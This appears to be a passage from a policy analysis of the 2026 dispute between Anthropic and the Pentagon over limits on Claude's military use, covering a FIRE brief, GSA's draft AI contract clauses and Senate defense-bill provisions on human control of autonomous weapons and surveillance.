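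FIRE's brief defends the developer on different grounds. It argues that Claude's safeguards are design choices that express Anthropic's values, so the First Amendment protects them from a government demand to change them. This would cover limits of principle as well as technical ones. But the argument may be too broad, because a developer could make the same objection to a law that required it to add safeguards. It also does little to help a company keep a government customer, since an agency doesn't have to buy a product just because the First Amendment protects it.

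Limits that each company sets for itself also protect the public unevenly. By May the Pentagon had cleared eight other suppliers for classified networks, so it could ask them for anything Anthropic refused. One company's refusal therefore protects few people. The presence of other suppliers also removes much of the reason for Wildeford's worry that one board could shape military doctrine. That worry was more serious in January, when Claude was the only model authorized for classified settings.

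Some critics have accused Anthropic's supporters of hypocrisy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favored government control of AI was now against it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has spent years calling for more government oversight of AI, rejects the charge as completely wrong. Supporting government oversight is compatible with opposing the Pentagon's demand. A safety law comes from a public vote and binds every developer, while the demand came from a customer that wanted better terms and threatened to punish Anthropic for refusing them.

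### Congress

A statute would apply no matter which company supplied the model. The Pentagon could not rewrite it the way it can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and legislators would have to vote on it in public.

Several groups wanted Congress involved. After the sanctions, technology founders, engineers, investors and executives circulated an open letter urging the Pentagon to withdraw the designation and settle the dispute through normal commercial channels. They also asked Congress to examine whether the government should use such powers against an American company. They did not ask the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits. FIRE's brief cites another letter, which figures from national security, business, civil society and technology sent to the leaders of the armed services committees on March 5.

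Retired military officers also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so not everyone with command experience sided with the Pentagon. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for the annual defense bill to include rules on safety, ethics and legal compliance.

Congress can be slow to set such limits. More than five years after Microsoft began waiting for a national law on police face recognition, Congress had not passed one. But it passes a defense authorization act every year, and it has already used one to legislate on military AI. The 2026 act set up a committee on the future of AI and a framework for assessing models, and addressed waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

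Congress might also permit what Anthropic refuses. The company could still decline to supply Claude for that use, but its argument that the law had failed to keep up would be weaker, because legislators would have considered and decided the question. For the surveillance limit in particular, which rests on a gap in the law and on democratic values, a vote in Congress would be a better answer than either side's contract language.

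### Two drafts of a purchasing rule

The first new rules came from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, which published a draft clause for contracts that include AI on March 6, a week after the sanctions began. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that agencies use to buy commercial products.

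GSA's draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would have overridden the seller's own policies where the two conflicted. The draft also said that the system "must not refuse" to produce an output or conduct an analysis because of the seller's "discretionary policies".

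That went further than an "any lawful use" clause alone, which does not prevent a model from refusing requests. But GSA added that the rule did not require a contractor to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A developer would probably have had to remove a filter that enforced its usage policy, but refusals that came from training might have remained. The draft also let an agency and a contractor revise the license for a particular order, so an agency willing to accept Anthropic's two bans could have restored them.

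Industry criticized the draft, including its unlimited license, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) recount in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA published a narrower version on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government's license would cover only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. GSA took comments until August 3 and does not appear to have issued a final clause.

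Under the June draft, an agency that bought a model to summarize letters from the public could not use the same license to search location records unless it listed such searches in its scope of work and the contractor agreed. The clause would leave both disputed uses to negotiation. It would not cancel Hegseth's order, which governs the Pentagon's own AI contracts.

### What the defense bill would settle

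In June, several Democrats in Congress introduced bills on military AI. One Senate bill, S. 4656, defines an autonomous weapon system almost exactly as the Pentagon's directive does, so it too covers more than the weapons Anthropic refused to support.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense authorization bill on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft mostly follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It also contains material from Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

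The committee's text would write into law the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and say more about what it requires. Autonomous weapons would have to:

- let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack;
- include a fail-safe way for a person to take manual control;
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
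- comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

These rules would still permit the 50 hypothetical drones that hunt tanks without a person approving each strike. The commander would have to be able to watch the drones and call them off, and the system would have to record why it chose each vehicle. Anthropic's ban would have ruled out these drones. The committee rejected that position and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

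The text does more to address the reliability objection. It would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by changing its own policy. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A new repository would hold data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This data could help a developer and the Pentagon agree on when a model is reliable enough, which Anthropic and the Pentagon never did. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, which would make the new checks hard to carry out.

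The committee also wants to ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning it from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out. Neither ban would resolve the dispute with Anthropic over the two uses.

The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals are. It probably wouldn't settle whether a Pentagon office may use AI to search location records it has bought.

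The bill was not yet law in early December. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate committee had approved its own. A text dated December 8 appears to be a compromise between the two chambers, because it provides for a joint explanatory statement. Its title on research includes requirements for autonomy in unmanned ships. The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if the final act contains them.

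Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported in October on another proposal, a bill that would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Reports could help officials notice problems with a model already in use, but voluntary guidance would not prohibit anything.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Weapons that attack without a human decision | Searches of purchased data on Americans |
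|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's March draft | Replaced in June | Permitted if lawful | Permitted if lawful |
| GSA's June draft | Not final | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Senate committee's defense bill | Not law | Permitted with supervision, testing and records | Probably not settled |
| Senate bill on AI contractors | Not law | Not settled | Not settled |

Contracts therefore still determine what an agency can do with purchased data. OpenAI's amended agreement with the Pentagon specifically mentions such data, while the reported terms of Google's do not.
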